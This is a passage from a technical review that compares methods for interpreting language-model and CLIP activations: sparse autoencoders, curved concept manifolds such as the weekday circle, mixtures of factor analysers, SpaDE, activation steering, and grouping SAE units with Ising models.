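The readability score is the average similarity, measured with the original CLIP model, between pictures that activate the same unit. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559 and two public SAEs for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521, against a baseline of 0.485 for the whole data set. The sparse units were therefore more coherent, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the public SAEs came from different CLIP models. Sparse CLIP's units were also active on a smaller share of pictures than those of at least one of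 the SAEs, and the pictures that activate a unit can more easily be similar when there are fewer of them. Training an SAE on the ordinary CLIP model from the same experiment would give a fairer comparison.

Another practical advantage of Sparse CLIP is that the same units describe both images and text. Earlier researchers who trained SAEs on CLIP's shared space found that most units responded only to images or only to text. Researchers can look for a shared unit's meaning in the captions that activate it as well as in the images. But the method requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing network.

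## Are single directions the right unit? Mixtures of factor analysers and curved concepts

NMF, ICA and SAEs all represent a concept as a single direction that has the same meaning everywhere in activation space. Moving further along the direction means having more of the concept. This suits a property that a text can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as being about sport. It works less well for the days of the week, because they form a repeating cycle and are not different amounts of one property.

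Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one's possible values, and both are usually nonzero.

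### What a sparsity penalty does to a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. With non-negative codes, a dictionary needs at least three columns to reach every point on the circle. If the columns are 120 degrees apart and one points at Monday, Monday's code is a single weight of 1. Tuesday lies almost halfway between two columns and needs weights of 1.07 and 0.90, or 1.98 in total. The average total over the week is 1.64. With seven columns, one for each day, every total is 1, so an L1 penalty favours seven columns over three.

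These seven units would be easy to interpret, but their codes don't show how the days are related. Monday shares no active unit with either Tuesday or Thursday, so the codes don't show which is closer to it. A continuous concept such as colour can be split among more than seven units. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more units, each active on a smaller arc. This may leave fewer units for rarer features.

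### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues looked for circles by grouping SAE columns that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by an automatic measure of irreducibility, and the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

The researchers then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. In early layers, changing the position on the circle to that of another day and setting the rest of the activation to its average had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only eight problems, about what guessing would give, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

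The points between the days on the circle may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Naming a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it.

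Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. If so, seven SAE units miss the order of the days but no values in between, so they describe the model better than the circle suggests. However, days of the week are themselves discrete, and the researchers did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

### The geometry behind each encoder

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a unit can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses this limit through a unit's receptive field, the set of inputs that activate it.

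In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a unit's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any flat boundary that puts the middle concept on the active side also includes at least one of the others, so no unit can respond to the middle one alone. In a TopK SAE, a unit is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its receptive field depends on the other units and can have a more flexible shape. TopK works best for concepts that differ in angle, but its fixed number of active units is a poor fit if some concepts have many more dimensions than others.

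Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster represented a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions.

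They also built an SAE called SpaDE, whose encoder uses distances instead of directions:

h = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w‖²)

SpaDE computes the squared distance from an input to each prototype point w, and sparsemax turns these distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. Each unit therefore responds to a region around its prototype. SpaDE's best units scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE was designed for data like this, in which each point belongs to one concept, whereas a language model's activation usually combines several.

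### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study the case where concepts combine. In their model, each concept has its own curve or surface, called a manifold, and an activation is the sum of one point from the manifold of each concept present.

They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of units is active on the whole manifold, and their weights give the position on it. In shattering, each unit covers its own stretch of the manifold and is the only one active there, like the seven weekday units. In dilution, many units with overlapping stretches are active together, so there are more units than the manifold needs and no single unit has a clear role.

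One theorem gives conditions under which an ideal sparse solver captures a manifold lying in a k-dimensional subspace. The reconstruction error must be small, k of the dictionary's columns must span the subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two columns must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a circle, k is 2, so the cosine limit is one third. But the solver can use negative weights, and an SAE cannot. Non-negative weights on two columns reach only a wedge of the plane, so the theorem's conditions are not sufficient for an SAE.

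Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they added SAE units one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the units could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of units exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. The SAEs had therefore not captured the manifolds compactly, and most were closest to dilution.

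To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some units that tracked the last digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. A decade and a digit are a sensible way to describe a year, and each part is easy to label. One could also read the split as a failure to represent time as a single curve, but using more units than a manifold has dimensions does not by itself make a description worse.

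### How a mixture of factor analysers works

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) changes what counts as a unit. Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described the method in 1996. It divides the space into regions and fits a separate factor analysis in each. For a data point in region k,

x = μₖ + Wₖz + e

where μₖ is the region's centre and the columns of Wₖ span a low-dimensional subspace around it. The rest is ordinary factor analysis, so each region is a flattened Gaussian cloud of points with covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

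The regions overlap, so the model computes how likely each one is to have produced a given point. This probability is the region's responsibility:

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of data that comes from region k, and N is the Gaussian density.

Suppose a sport region is centred at (4, 0) and a politics region at (0, 4), and the two are equally common with noise variance 1. Each region has one column, (2, 0) for sport and (0, 2) for politics. An article at (6, 1) is almost certainly in the sport region. Its offset from the centre is (2, 1), and its posterior mean under factor analysis is z = 0.8. The model describes the article as the centre (4, 0) plus a local offset of (1.6, 0), and treats the remaining (0.4, 1) as noise. An article at (2, 2) gets a responsibility of 0.5 from each region.

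In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues fitted MFAs to two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each MFA had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten columns per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. They initialised the centres with k-means, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to increase the likelihood of the data. The largest models have 352,000 vectors, counting both centres and columns, so they are as overcomplete as many SAEs.

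Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for film genres. The rotation ambiguity of factor analysis also applies within each region, so only the subspace as a whole has a definite meaning. Shafran and colleagues list the words that individual columns promote. In a region for superheroes, one column promotes words about Superman and another promotes words about Batman. These examples are suggestive, but another training run could find the same subspace with different columns.

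An MFA also splits a curved concept into pieces, because it covers the curve with flat patches. Happiness and surprise, for example, fell into separate regions. The distances between the regions' centres help show which pieces belong together. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

### Two parts against dozens

Shafran and colleagues compared how much of an activation people can interpret with MFA and with SAEs. They wrote each activation as a sum of vectors, marked each vector as interpretable or not, and divided the total length of the interpretable vectors by the total length of all the vectors. Over 50 activations per method, the average ratio was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs.

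The gap is less informative than it looks because the two methods were tested differently. For an SAE, a language model judged whether each active unit's published description fitted the context. Such descriptions are sometimes wrong, as Liu and Han found when they compared SAE units with ICA units. For an MFA's offset, annotators looked at the activation's nearest neighbours within the region and judged whether these neighbours shared a concept that the most distant points lacked. This test did not require a description written in advance.

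An MFA also has only two parts to explain, while an SAE may have dozens. If the centre has length 8 and the offset length 2, a readable centre alone gives a score of 0.8. But a readable centre can explain little. For example, the label "the word 'in'" fits every activation in a region for that word, but leaves out everything the model represents about the sentence. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of parts, or measure how well their descriptions predict what the model does next.

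The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower errors in every setting, but in their figures the largest MFA had lower error in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centres had less than a third of the SAE's error. It is hard to believe that a well-matched SAE would do so badly, and a few extreme activations may have distorted the average. Bhalla and colleagues tested another layer of Llama, where MFA explained about 55% of the variance, SpaDE 62% and the ordinary SAEs at least 84%.

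### Locating and steering concepts

Another test measured whether an MFA's parts can be used to change a specific fact inside the model. It included RAVEL's edits of facts about cities and a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, a training procedure chose which parts to replace, while DAS, a supervised method, searches directly for the best subspace. The table shows accuracy in percent.

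| Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task, but Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the ones trained on 100 million activations. They reported results from the best settings. The SAEs were large dictionaries trained on general text.

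A control experiment also casts doubt on the role of the regions. On RAVEL, a single factor analysis with no regions scored as well as the MFA, so local geometry cannot explain the MFA's 14-point lead over the SAE on Gemma's continent task. On multiple choice, the single factor analysis scored only about 35% on both models, but this may be because it had too few directions rather than because it lacked regions. It had no more columns than one region of the MFA, and PCA, which also has no regions, came within three points of the MFA on Gemma and beat it on Llama.

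For steering, Shafran and colleagues returned to the large MFAs and moved an activation x part of the way towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

On Gemma, this gave a median score roughly twice that of SAEs steered in the usual way, by adding a unit's direction. On Llama the improvement was about a third, except in layer 8, where MFA did less well. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method. MFA expressed its concepts more strongly than the SAEs but usually made the text slightly less fluent. In the later Gemma layer, average fluency was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three MFAs and 1.00 for the SAE, on a scale from 0 to 2.

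Steering worked better when it moved the activation towards the centre than when it added the centre to the activation. In one Gemma layer, adding the centre instead reduced the average score from 0.24 to 0.12. A centre is a typical activation for its region, so moving towards it keeps the activation in a range that is common in the model. These results favour centres as steering targets, but they provide little evidence about the local subspaces, which the experiment did not use. K-means also produces centres, but the comparison did not include it.

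### Groups of SAE units

Researchers who favour SAEs can reply that a dictionary of directions may contain a curved concept even if no single unit represents it. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping SAE columns, and steering with the resulting plane worked almost as well as steering with one fitted to labelled days. On this view, researchers need a better way to interpret SAE units together.

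Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are a poor guide to which units belong together. Two units that capture a circle may be at right angles, and units for opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. They use patterns of activity instead. Let sᵢ be 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

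The first sum runs over pairs of units, and hᵢ, which is not a code entry here, accounts for how often each unit is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two units tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the other units are known. Units that shatter a manifold have strong negative couplings, so the method can group them even though they are never active together.

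In a check with three units each for days, colours and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but column similarity did not. Without labels, the method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. SAEs that differed unit by unit agreed closely when the researchers compared their codes on a single manifold. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable columns changed between runs but spanned the same directions.

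SAEs also have an advantage when concepts combine. If any of seven days can occur with any of ten topics, a dictionary of directions can describe every combination with 17 units, while a method that represents each combination by its own point needs 70. Suppose one concept always adds a component of a certain size at right angles to the other concept's manifold. Bhalla and colleagues prove that points which closely cover the combinations then cannot also lie close to that manifold. An MFA's offsets can represent some of this variation, but its centres have the same problem.

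The evidence for grouping is still limited, since the check used only nine units. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because units that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. Block-sparse featurizers build the groups into the model by switching whole sets of directions on and off together. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that a group with enough directions to represent a concept may still not learn it. GGF therefore links annotated objects to particular groups during training, which requires the labels that unsupervised methods were meant to avoid.
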